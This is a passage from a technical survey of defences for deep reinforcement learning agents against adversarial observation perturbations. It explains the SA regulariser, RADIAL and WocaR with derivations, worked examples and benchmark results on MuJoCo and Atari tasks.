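- The KL divergence is $0.1^2 / (2 \times 0.5^2) = 0.02$.
- Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$.
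- The exact distance is $2\Phi(0.1) - 1 \approx 0.08$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its argument is half the shift divided by the standard deviation.

Pinsker's inequality therefore overstates the distance by about a quarter. Even the exact distance is eight times the level at which the value bound stops being informative at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the standard deviation of the exploration noise were 0.1, the same shift would give a KL divergence of 0.5, which is 25 times as large. Raising the noise would lower the divergence without making the mean any less sensitive, but Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a function of the mean network's weights alone.

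For DDPG's single actions, total variation distance is useless as it stands, because two different actions are at distance 1 even if they differ by a thousandth of a degree. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the action. If $d$ is the distance between the actions at $s$ and $\hat s$, the total variation distance between the noisy policies is approximately

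$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{d}{\sigma}$$

when $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The published formula is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;d/\sigma$, which is twice as large. The difference arises because the proof leaves out the factor of one half in the usual definition of total variation distance, which Achiam and colleagues' theorem includes. For the steering example, the published formula gives 0.16 instead of 0.08. Training is unaffected, since the constant only rescales the penalty weight. Without constants, the penalty is

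$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DDPG}} = \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(s) - \pi(\hat s) \rVert_2 .$$

The penalty does not include the noise. Zhang and colleagues note that the smoothing can wait until testing. If the agent then acts without noise, however, the theorem applies to a smoothed version of the policy, not the policy the agent is using.

For DQN, the total variation distance is 0 if the top-ranked action stays the same and 1 if it changes. This gives no gradient, so Zhang and colleagues penalise the difference between the $Q$-values instead. If $a^*(s)$ is the action with the highest $Q$-value at the true state, the penalty is

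$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}} = \sum_s \max\Bigl\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \bigl[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*(s))\bigr],\; -c \Bigr\},$$

where $c$ is a small positive margin. Suppose $c = 0.1$ and the car's network prefers to go straight on. If some allowed observation makes "left" lead by 0.05, the penalty at this state is 0.05 and training pushes the two values apart. Once "straight on" leads by at least 0.1 at every allowed observation, the penalty stays at −0.1 and has no further effect. Loss functions of this shape, flat beyond a margin, are called hinge losses.

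The hinge resembles a robust loss for classifiers, with $a^*(s)$ as the correct label. But unlike a classifier's labels, which are supplied from outside the network, $a^*(s)$ is the network's own current choice and may be wrong. Applying the penalty from the start would make arbitrary early preferences harder to change. Zhang and colleagues train without it for the first 1.5 million of 6 million frames and then gradually raise the perturbation budget.

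The averaged form of the value bound is much more informative for DQN than the original 2020 bound. If the top action can change in even one state, the largest distance is 1 and the original bound allows a loss of 19,802, although the largest possible loss is 200. If the states where it can change make up a thousandth of the clean agent's discounted visits, the averaged bound limits the loss to 20. If the action cannot change in any state, both bounds are 0.

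### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues added the penalties to all three algorithms and called the results SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN. They trained each in two versions, one that searched for the inner maximum and one that used an upper bound on it.

The SA-PPO experiments used three simulated walking tasks in MuJoCo, with 2 million training steps for Hopper and Walker2d and 10 million for Humanoid. Only the penalty weight was tuned, and the other settings were those already chosen for ordinary PPO. The perturbation budget rose linearly from zero over the first three quarters of training. Each trained agent was then tested under five kinds of perturbation: random noise, a critic-based attack, MAD, RS, and a combination of MAD and RS. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, and "attacked" means the lowest average under any of the five.

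| Task and budget | PPO clean | PPO attacked | SA-PPO (search) clean | SA-PPO (search) attacked | SA-PPO (bound) clean | SA-PPO (bound) attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

The penalty raised the return under attack in every task, and on Humanoid it also considerably raised the return without attacks. PPO with previously published settings reached only about 2,000 on Humanoid, so Zhang and colleagues retuned its learning rates to get a stronger baseline before making the comparison. They trained PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times on each task, and the median and both quartiles of the return under attack were higher with the penalty. Agents trained directly on attacked observations did far worse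 than ordinary PPO.

The search version had the higher return under attack on all three tasks, even though it gives no guarantee. Andam and colleagues report in their 2026 paper on importance sampling that the search code contained a bug that most later codebases inherited.

The penalty left only small changes in action, but some of them were still very harmful. MAD maximises the quantity that SA-PPO minimises, and it lowered the bound-trained Hopper agent's return only from 3,704 to 3,443. RS, which targets the estimated value instead, lowered it to 1,236.

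Guaranteed upper bounds on the KL divergence show the same thing. Zhang and colleagues report bounds of 0.12 on Hopper, 0.098 on Walker2d and 3.5 on Humanoid for the bound-trained agents, compared with about 32, 32 and 925,000 for ordinary PPO. The penalty clearly made the policies less sensitive. But a KL divergence of 0.12 between Gaussians of equal covariance still allows a total variation distance of about 0.20, roughly 20 times the level at which the value bound becomes uninformative.

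The order of the tasks by KL bound also doesn't match their order by how much damage an attack can do. The strongest attack reduced the Hopper agent's return by 67 per cent and the Walker2d agent's by 54 per cent, but the Humanoid agent's by only 27 per cent, although Humanoid has by far the largest KL bound. That bound may be especially loose because Humanoid observations have 376 coordinates. Even so, the size of a change in action is evidently a poor guide to the loss of return across different tasks.

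For SA-DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained each agent 11 times on five tasks and reported the run with the median return under its strongest attack. The median run is a fairer summary than the best run because results in reinforcement learning vary widely between runs. They used the same five kinds of attack. The next table gives clean return, then attacked return.

| Task and budget | DDPG | SA-DDPG (search) | SA-DDPG (bound) |
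|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Inverted Pendulum, 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher, 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The penalty improved the attacked return on all five tasks. The clean return rose on Ant and Walker2d and fell slightly on Hopper and Reacher. Some of these returns varied widely between episodes. The bound-trained Walker2d agent's attacked return averaged 1,986 with a standard deviation of 1,993, so the robot walked well in some episodes and fell early in others.

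The SA-DQN experiments used four Atari games with a budget of 1/255 and a ten-step PGD attack. The attack reduced the returns of ordinary DQN agents from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. The penalised agents had the following returns without and with the attack.

| Game | SA-DQN (search) | SA-DQN (bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
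| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

For DQN, the bound version was clearly better under attack, the reverse of the result for PPO. In Freeway its clean return was four points lower, but the attack did not reduce it. Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 steps did not lower its returns further. Training on a single graphics card took roughly 15 hours per game for ordinary DQN, 40 for the search version and 50 for the bound version.

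None of these experiments included an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, since SA-RL and PA-AD came later. The SA-PPO and SA-DDPG figures in particular are best read as results against attacks known in 2020. When Andam and colleagues trained a new SA-PPO agent on Walker2d and ran more than 2,000 learned attackers against it, its return fell from 6,129 to 401.

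## RADIAL: a training loss built from output bounds

The SA regulariser penalises a change of action whether or not the new action is worse. RADIAL, short for Robust ADversarIAl Loss, also takes into account how much the agent would expect to lose from the change. Oikarinen and colleagues train the network on a weighted sum of two losses,

$$L_{\text{RADIAL}} = \kappa\, L_{\text{standard}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

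$L_{\text{standard}}$ is the learning algorithm's ordinary loss. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ depends on guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over the perturbation set, computed with interval bound propagation (IBP). Dividing the weighted sum of these two losses by $\kappa$ gives the general form $L_{\text{DRL}} + \lambda L_{\text{robust}}$ with penalty weight $\lambda = (1-\kappa)/\kappa$, so $\kappa = 0.8$ gives $\lambda = 0.25$.

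$L_{\text{adv}}$ can be either an upper bound on the ordinary loss under perturbation or a measure of how far the output intervals of different actions overlap. DQN can use either, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) reports that the overlap version works better.

### Bounding the DQN loss

An ordinary DQN update squares the difference between the target $T$ and the estimate for the action taken, $a$. To bound this loss, RADIAL replaces the estimate with whichever end of its interval is further from the target. The other actions have no target, because the agent did not try them, so their unperturbed $Q$-values take its place:

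$$L_{\text{adv}} = \bigl(T - \tilde Q(s,a)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{y \ne a} \bigl(Q(s,y) - \tilde Q(s,y)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is whichever end of the interval makes each term larger. Suppose three actions have $Q$-values of 10, 9.8 and 4, the agent takes the first, and its target is also 10. If a perturbation can move each value by up to 1, each term is 1 and the loss is 3. If it can move them by up to 3, the loss is 27. The action worth 4 contributes as much as the others, although its exact value hardly matters as long as it stays well below 10.

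### Penalising overlap between actions

The overlap loss depends on whether a perturbation could change the ranking of the actions, and on how much that would cost. Let $a$ be the agent's current action and $d_y = \max\{0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\}$ the estimated loss from taking $y$ instead. With $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$ for the lower and upper limits from IBP, the loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{y \ne a} d_y \,\max\Bigl\{0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_y\Bigr\}.$$

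The difference $\overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a)$ is positive when the two intervals overlap. The added margin, half the gap between the two $Q$-values, keeps the penalty active until the intervals are that far apart.

With the same three actions, the calculation is as follows.

| Action's $Q$-value | Gap $d_y$ | Overlap term, bounds ±1 | Contribution | Overlap term, bounds ±3 | Contribution |
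|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 0.2 | 10.8 − 9 + 0.1 = 1.9 | 0.38 | 12.8 − 7 + 0.1 = 5.9 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 − 9 + 3 = −1, so 0 | 0 | 7 − 7 + 3 = 3 | 18 |
| Total | | | 0.38 | | 19.18 |

At ±1, only the second-best action could overtake the best, and choosing it would lower the estimated value by 0.2. At ±3, the worst action's interval just touches the best action's, and the worst action accounts for 94 per cent of the loss. Widening the bounds from ±1 to ±3 multiplies the loss by about 50.

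When every interval has the same radius $r$, an action with gap $d$ contributes $2rd - d^2/2$ if $d < 4r$ and nothing otherwise. The contribution is small for near-equal actions, because confusing them does little harm. It peaks at $d = 2r$, where the intervals stop overlapping, and falls to zero at $d = 4r$, where the space between them is half the gap. With bounds of ±3, the action worth 4 is at the peak.

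While two intervals overlap, training could lower the loss by raising the estimated value of the worse action, which shrinks the gap $d_y$. Treating $d_y$ as a constant when computing the gradient prevents this, so training can lower the loss only by tightening the bounds or moving the values apart.

Oikarinen and colleagues also use the overlap loss for A3C, a policy-based algorithm that runs several copies of the agent in parallel. A3C has no $Q$-values, so the loss instead uses the policy network's outputs, one for each action.

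### The difference from the SA hinge

The SA penalty for DQN uses only the action that could overtake the preferred one by the most. With the intervals above and a small margin, it equals 10.8 − 9 = 1.8 at ±1 and 12.8 − 7 = 5.8 at ±3. Both figures come entirely from the action worth 9.8. At ±3, the SA penalty therefore pushes apart the values of two almost equally good actions, while nearly all of the RADIAL loss comes from the action worth 6 less than the preferred one.

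Weighting by the gap has a theoretical justification. Suppose the $Q$-values are accurate and an adversary can only cause actions that are at most 0.2 worse than the agent's own choice. Each wrong action then lowers the expected return by at most 0.2 compared with choosing correctly at that step and continuing without an attack. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is at most 0.2 × 100 = 20, even if the adversary changes the action at every step. The earlier bound based on total variation distance would not rule out any amount of loss here.

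The two penalties produce different agents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, trained SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN from the same ordinary agents at a budget of 1/255. They measured the action certification rate, the share of steps at which bounds prove that no allowed perturbation can change the chosen action. In Pong, the rate was 100 per cent for the bound-trained SA agent and 89.8 per cent for RADIAL, but both had the maximum return of 21 with and without a PGD attack. In BankHeist, the SA agent had the higher rate, 99.1 per cent against 98.2, but RADIAL had the higher return under attack, 1,342 against 1,232. An agent with fewer certified actions can still do as well under attack if changing the uncertified ones does no harm. Some uncertified actions may also be impossible to change, since the bounds are loose.

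RADIAL gives up one advantage of the SA penalty because it bounds each $Q$-value separately instead of bounding the difference between two. In the earlier example of two actions worth $10h$ and $10h - 1$, the difference is always 1, so the SA hinge is at its minimum. At $h = 1$, RADIAL compares the intervals $[9, 11]$ and $[8, 10]$ and assigns a loss of $1 \times (10 - 9 + 0.5) = 1.5$, although no perturbation can change the ranking.

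Zhang and colleagues rejected plain IBP for SA-DQN, calling it too inaccurate and liable to make training unstable. IBP's benefit for RADIAL is speed. On identical hardware, Li and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train RADIAL-DQN for 4.5 million frames and 27 hours for SA-DQN. They began with agents that had already trained for 6 million steps without a penalty, so the $Q$-values that set the gaps were no longer arbitrary. They then raised the budget gradually from zero over the next 4 million steps.

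Loose intervals also limit the perturbation budgets at which RADIAL works. Wu and Vorobeychik point out that the IBP bounds are informative only when the budget is small. As the worked example shows, if the intervals become so wide that those of all the actions overlap, the loss is large almost everywhere, including in states where no real perturbation would change the action.

RADIAL also relies on the network's own estimates of the gaps, which can be wrong. If a car's network wrongly gives turning left a higher value than going straight on, the overlap loss pushes the two values further apart, and it pushes harder when the gap is larger. The SA hinge can also entrench a wrong choice. Li and colleagues argue that robustness objectives of this kind diverge from the ordinary training loss and can lead the agent to learn worse actions. In their RoadRunner runs, the clean return of RADIAL-DQN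 tended to fall as robust training continued.

### The loss for PPO

For PPO, RADIAL bounds the ordinary loss. Let $A$ be the estimated advantage of a sampled action and $\rho$ the probability of that action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO minimises

$$-\min\bigl\{\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\bigr\},$$

where the clip function limits $\rho$ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, a common setting. If the action is better than average, the loss is highest when its probability is lowest. If it is worse than average, the loss is highest when its probability is highest. RADIAL therefore replaces the current probability with a guaranteed lower bound when $A$ is positive and an upper bound when $A$ is negative. The result is at least as large as the ordinary loss at any observation in the perturbation set.

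For continuous actions, the bounds on the probability density follow from the bounds on the mean of the Gaussian policy. Take a steering policy with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and suppose an adversary can shift the mean to anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The agent sampled the action 0.3, and the policy has not changed since, so $\rho = 1$.

- The density at 0.3 is lowest when the mean is at −0.1, which gives $\rho = e^{-0.14} \approx 0.87$. If the advantage is 2, the loss rises from −2 to −1.74.
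- The density is highest when the mean is at 0.1, which gives $\rho = e^{0.10} \approx 1.11$. If the advantage is −2, the loss rises from 2 to 2.21.

Training can lower the loss for a good action by moving the mean towards it or by making the mean less sensitive, since both raise the lower bound on the action's probability. Clipping also takes effect later under RADIAL. The ordinary loss stops falling once a good action is 20 per cent more probable than before, whereas the RADIAL loss can keep falling until the lower bound is 20 per cent above the old probability.

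RADIAL multiplies the ratio by the advantage, so a shift in steering gets more weight beside a wall than in an empty car park, where most actions have an advantage near zero. The SA penalty does not weight shifts by advantage.

The bound is pessimistic even when the limits on the mean are exact. Suppose steering straight is good and sharp turns in either direction are bad. For a sharp right turn, RADIAL assumes that the adversary has moved the mean to the right, and for a sharp left turn, to the left. A real adversary has to choose one false observation before the policy samples an action, so it cannot make both turns as probable as RADIAL assumes.

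Andam and colleagues later interpreted this loss, without clipping, as the negative of the expected advantage when actions come from a worst-case policy instead of the clean one. They proved that this quantity, divided by $1 - \gamma$, bounds the return lost to the strongest adversary only when a multiple of the total variation distance between the two policies is added. This extra term is the SA penalty, so RADIAL's loss for PPO doesn't limit the lost return by itself.

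The overlap loss does not work for continuous actions because it needs a separate output for each action, whereas the policy network for a steering angle outputs only the centre of a distribution. Comparing the probability densities of individual angles would not help either. Angles next to the chosen one have almost the same density, so any uncertainty about the mean makes their intervals overlap. Even a very robust policy could not separate them, and it does not need to, since a thousandth of a degree makes no practical difference to steering.

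### Results on Atari, ProcGen and MuJoCo

Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested them at up to 5/255, which shows whether robustness extends to perturbations larger than those used in training. In RoadRunner at 3/255, RADIAL had a return under attack of 39,560, compared with 20,170 for SA-DQN.

Results at the larger budgets depend heavily on the attack. Wu and Vorobeychik say the A3C version tolerates perturbations of up to 5/255 in Pong, the best result before their own. But when they attacked RADIAL-DQN at that budget with 30 steps of PGD, its return fell to −17.7, close to the minimum of −21. RADIAL's training targets small independent changes to each pixel. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found that ordinary agents withstood several natural changes to the image,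 such as shifts and rotations, better than RADIAL and SA agents did.

ProcGen games generate their levels at random, so agents can be trained on some levels and tested on others. In Jumper, the clean return on the training levels was 24 per cent lower with RADIAL (6.59) than with ordinary PPO (8.69). In CoinRun, the clean return on unseen levels was almost the same with RADIAL (6.66) as with PPO (6.65). One possible explanation is that RADIAL mainly suppresses details that the agent has memorised from its training levels, but a comparison across two different games cannot establish this.

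The MuJoCo results were also mixed. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO had a higher return than both SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO at budgets up to 0.075. But the learned attacks described earlier drove ordinary PPO's return below zero at a budget of 0.15, so it is not safe on this task.

Oikarinen and colleagues also noticed that an attack sometimes raised an agent's return. This can happen because most of these attacks do not minimise the return directly. PGD against DQN is designed to make any other action rank first, and that action may be better than the original if the network had ranked them wrongly. This is more likely after RADIAL training, which does little to prevent switches between actions of similar value, so many of the switches an attack can still cause are of this kind. A critic-based attack targets actions that the critic rates poorly, but these may be helpful if the critic is wrong.

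*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a later test of a RADIAL-PPO agent on Hopper. The agent's return was 3,254 without an attack and 3,706 under a critic-based attack with a budget of 0.075, but it fell to 993 under the learned attack SA-RL.

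## WocaR: estimating and raising the worst-case value

RADIAL's overlap loss computes its gaps from ordinary $Q$-values, which estimate the return after an action if nobody attacks afterwards. An action can have nearly the highest $Q$-value and still lead to a state where the next false observation causes a disaster. Liang and colleagues raise this objection against sensitivity penalties in general. In their example, an agent walks home past a bomb. Two policies get home equally well without an attack, but one of them passes right beside the bomb. A penalty may keep every change in that policy's actions small, but a small change is enough to hit the bomb. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to crossing a valley in fog, where a long, wide bridge is better than a short, narrow one.

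WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, estimates the return under attack and trains the policy to raise it. It adds three parts to an ordinary learning algorithm. A second critic estimates the worst-case value of each action, a term in the policy loss favours actions for which this value is high, and an SA-style penalty is weighted more heavily in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. Unlike attack-driven training, WocaR needs no trained adversary or extra episodes.

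### The worst-case critic

Let $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions that an adversary can induce in state $s$ by choosing an observation from $B(s)$. The policy here is the deterministic one that the agent follows after training, so each observation leads to a single action. Let $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ be the expected discounted return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the strongest adversary chooses every later observation. It satisfies

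$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\Bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Bigr].$$

This is the earlier equation for $\tilde V$ written in terms of actions, since $\tilde V(s)$ is the minimum of $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ over the inducible actions. The same argument proves that this equation has exactly one solution.

WocaR fits a network to this equation much as DQN fits its $Q$-network. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the target is $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the minimum at $s'$. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 and ends up beside a wall. Given its true position, the policy would drive straight on, which has a worst-case value of 20, but some allowed reading would make it turn towards the wall, which has a worst-case value of −50. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $1 - 49.5 = -48.5$, even though the car did not turn and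 no adversary was present. The critic can be trained on ordinary experience because the recorded reward and next state depend only on the action the agent took.

WocaR uses the network bounds described earlier to find a set that contains every inducible action and possibly some others. The extra actions can't raise the estimate, because adding actions to a set never raises its minimum, and a lower value at the next state never raises the value at the present one. Suppose we solve the equation by repeated passes from the same starting guess, once with the exact set and once with the larger set. After every pass, the values computed with the larger set are at or below those computed with the exact set. The same holds in the limit, so the larger set gives a lower bound on the true worst-case value.

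This guarantee holds for the exact solution of the equation, but a trained network only approximates that solution, so its estimate can be too high or too low in any state. Errors build up because each target contains the network's own estimate for the next state. If the network's estimates differ from their targets by up to 0.5, they can differ from the exact solution by up to $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, which is 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Taking a minimum over noisy estimates also tends to select ones that are too low.

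For continuous actions, Liang and colleagues look for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, and if the search misses it, the target is too high. In their notes on the MuJoCo agents, they also mention using PGD to bound the policy's output, although their pseudocode uses IBP. PGD can miss inducible actions, which again makes the estimate too high. The critic's output is therefore not a certificate. In tests on Walker2d and Ant, it rose and fell with the actual return under PA-AD, but training normalised the rewards, so the two were on different scales and the comparison can't establish that the estimate was below the actual return.

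Andam and colleagues use importance sampling instead of the extra network. They estimate the worst-case return by reweighting ordinary episodes according to how probable each action would have been under attack. But these weights multiply from step to step, so over a long episode they can shrink to zero or grow very large.

### Choosing the safer route

The second part of WocaR adds the following term to the policy loss, averaged over the states in the batch:

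$$L_{\text{wst}} = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\underline{Q}(s,a).$$

Its weight $\kappa$ sets how much the worst-case value counts relative to the ordinary value.

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes. The short one is worth 10, or −100 if an adversary changes one action along the way. The detour is worth 8 whatever the adversary does.

| Route | Ordinary value | Worst-case value | Ordinary value plus $\kappa$ times worst-case value |
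|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | −100 | $10 - 100\kappa$ |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | $8 + 8\kappa$ |

The detour has the higher total when $8 + 8\kappa > 10 - 100\kappa$, so the policy takes it for any $\kappa$ above $2/108$, or about 0.019. The switch lowers the clean return from 10 to 8 and raises the worst-case return from −100 to 8. An SA penalty would not cause the switch if the adversary can change the policy's actions equally on both routes, because the penalty would be the same for both.

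With a weight of $\kappa$, an agent ranks the routes as if it expected the strongest adversary in a fraction $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ of its episodes. At the threshold this fraction is about 1.8 per cent. Liang and colleagues raised $\kappa$ gradually from zero to 0.8 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and to 0.5 on Ant, which corresponds to expecting an attack in 44 and 33 per cent of episodes respectively. These settings are cautious for an agent that will rarely meet an adversary.

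Loose bounds can reduce the agent's clean return without making it any safer. If no allowed observation can flip the action on the short route, but the bounds fail to rule out a flip, the critic still assigns the route −100. The agent then takes the detour and loses 2.

In PPO, WocaR adds $\kappa\,\underline{Q}(s,a)$ to the advantage of each sampled action. Andam and colleagues point out that, without clipping, subtracting the worst-case value of the state from this term leaves the gradient unchanged, so only differences between actions matter. PPO's clipping makes the term's overall level matter too, because it depends on the sign of the sum, which the added term can change.

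For DQN, WocaR trains an ordinary $Q$-network, the worst-case critic and a third network that chooses the actions. The target for the third network is a weighted average of the values from the other two. In the route example, a weight of $\kappa$ on the worst-case value and $1-\kappa$ on the ordinary one would move the threshold slightly, to $2/110$.

### Weighting the penalty by state importance

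The policy term changes which action the agent prefers at the true observation. It does not directly train the network to act well at false ones. If a small perturbation can still produce a very different action, the set of inducible actions stays large and the worst-case value stays low. The third part of WocaR therefore penalises changes in the policy, as the SA regulariser does, but multiplies the penalty in each state by an importance weight,

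$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The weight is the difference in value between the best and worst actions. The weight is 110 at the critical point on the short route, where one action leads to 10 and another to −100. It is 0 on the detour, where every action leads to 8, so the policy may change there without penalty. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found a high weight when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and a low one when the next move hardly mattered.

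The penalty can also make the detour unnecessary. If training makes the critical action impossible to flip, and the bounds are tight enough to confirm this, the worst-case value of the short route rises from −100 to 10. The agent can then take the short route and keep the full clean return.

PPO has no $Q$-network, so its version of WocaR uses $V(s) - \min_a \underline{Q}(s,a)$ as the weight. This avoids training another network, but the weight can be large even when the choice of action makes no difference. Suppose every action in a state leads onto the short route, where the adversary can flip the critical action later. The ordinary value is 10 and every action has a worst-case value of −100, so the weight is 110, while the original definition would give 0.

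Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for combining the policy term with an SA penalty. Let $G$ be the return lost to the strongest adversary, $\bar\delta$ the average total variation distance between the clean and the attacked policy, and $\alpha = 2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ the corrected constant from the SA bound. Their theorem limits $G$ to the policy term, written with advantages and divided by $1-\gamma$, plus $2\alpha\bar\delta$. But by a standard identity for the difference in return between two policies,

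$$G = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\underline{Q}(s,a) - \tilde V(s)\bigr],$$

where the average is over the states and actions of the clean policy. The first term of the theorem is therefore $-G$, and the theorem says that $G \le -G + 2\alpha\bar\delta$. This simplifies to $G \le \alpha\bar\delta$, which is the corrected SA bound again. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that combining the two terms gives a better guarantee than the SA penalty alone. The practical reason for the combination is stronger, since the policy term steers the agent away from dangerous states and the penalty makes the remaining ones less dangerous.

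### The original results

Liang and colleagues tested the DQN version on four Atari games. The table gives the return without an attack, then the return under PA-AD at a budget of 3/255.

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −19.0 | 21 / 18.7 | 21 / 13.2 | 21 / 19.7 |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 4.7 | 30.0 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 10.8 | 31.2 / 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 102 | 1,245 / 489 | 1,178 / 508 | 1,220 / 754 |
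| RoadRunner | 45,527 / 203 | 44,638 / 5,516 | 44,675 / 1,290 | 44,156 / 8,239 |

WocaR had the highest attacked return in every game, with little loss of clean return. It still lost more than 80 per cent of its return under attack in RoadRunner. Its advantage was much smaller at an attack budget of 1/255, where the attacked returns in BankHeist were 1,096 for WocaR, 1,054 for SA and 1,035 for RADIAL.

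The comparison for the PPO version included PA-ATLA, an attack-driven method that alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD adversary against it. The next table gives the clean return and the lowest of the average returns under random noise, MAD, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Task and budget | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
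| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, WocaR trained for 2 million steps, the same number as SA-PPO, half as many as RADIAL and 40 per cent as many as PA-ATLA. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR agent lowered its body. Like the detour in the route example, a low posture may be slower but leaves more room for error.

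These figures were strong for 2022, and the evaluation used 100 trained adversaries for each type of learned attack. Later tests have been less favourable. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports a lowest return of 1,171 for a WocaR agent on Hopper, less than half the original figure and slightly below an SA agent's 1,286.

Liang and colleagues also tested 40 values of $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Higher values generally raised the return under attack and lowered the clean return. Removing the importance weight made WocaR less robust on all four MuJoCo tasks. Adding this weight to SA-PPO made SA-PPO more robust, so the weight seems useful even without a worst-case term in the policy loss.

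Removing the whole penalty also reduced robustness. On Hopper, the agent without the penalty still did better than attack-driven agents that used a sensitivity penalty. The paper attributes most of WocaR's robustness to the policy term. That conclusion now looks doubtful, because WocaR without its penalty did badly in the much larger 2026 tests by Andam and colleagues, with a return below zero on HalfCheetah.

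### The difficulty with off-policy learning

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from steps taken by the latest policy. Off-policy algorithms such as DQN and DDPG also reuse older steps and usually need fewer interactions with the environment. WocaR's critic seems well suited to them because it can learn from any recorded step.

Nakanishi and colleagues tried this in 2024 with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions that resembles DDPG but rewards the policy for varying its actions. Their WocaR version of SAC learned two small pendulum tasks. On Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, it learned well at first, but its performance collapsed as the perturbation budget grew during training. Bounds tighter than IBP's did not prevent this, so loose bounds were probably not the main cause.

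They attribute this to a mismatch between the critic and the policy. The critic's target depends on what the policy does at perturbed observations, but the policy update uses only true ones, so the policy doesn't learn to act well under perturbation. As the budget grows, perturbations can induce worse actions, the critic's estimates keep falling, and the policy learns from values that are far too low.

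An experiment in the follow-up paper, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. The paper presents VALT, which builds the adversary into the agent's main critic and also updates the policy on perturbed observations. One version of VALT had a clean return of 6,251 on Ant. Removing the adversary from the policy update but keeping it in the critic, as in WocaR, reduced the return to 3. Removing it from the critic instead gave a return of 6,318.

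However, the SAC experiments may not be a fair test of the full method. The two policy losses that Nakanishi and colleagues tried include the worst-case value but not the sensitivity penalty, which is the part of WocaR that trains the policy network on perturbed observations. Including the penalty might have prevented or at least delayed the collapse.

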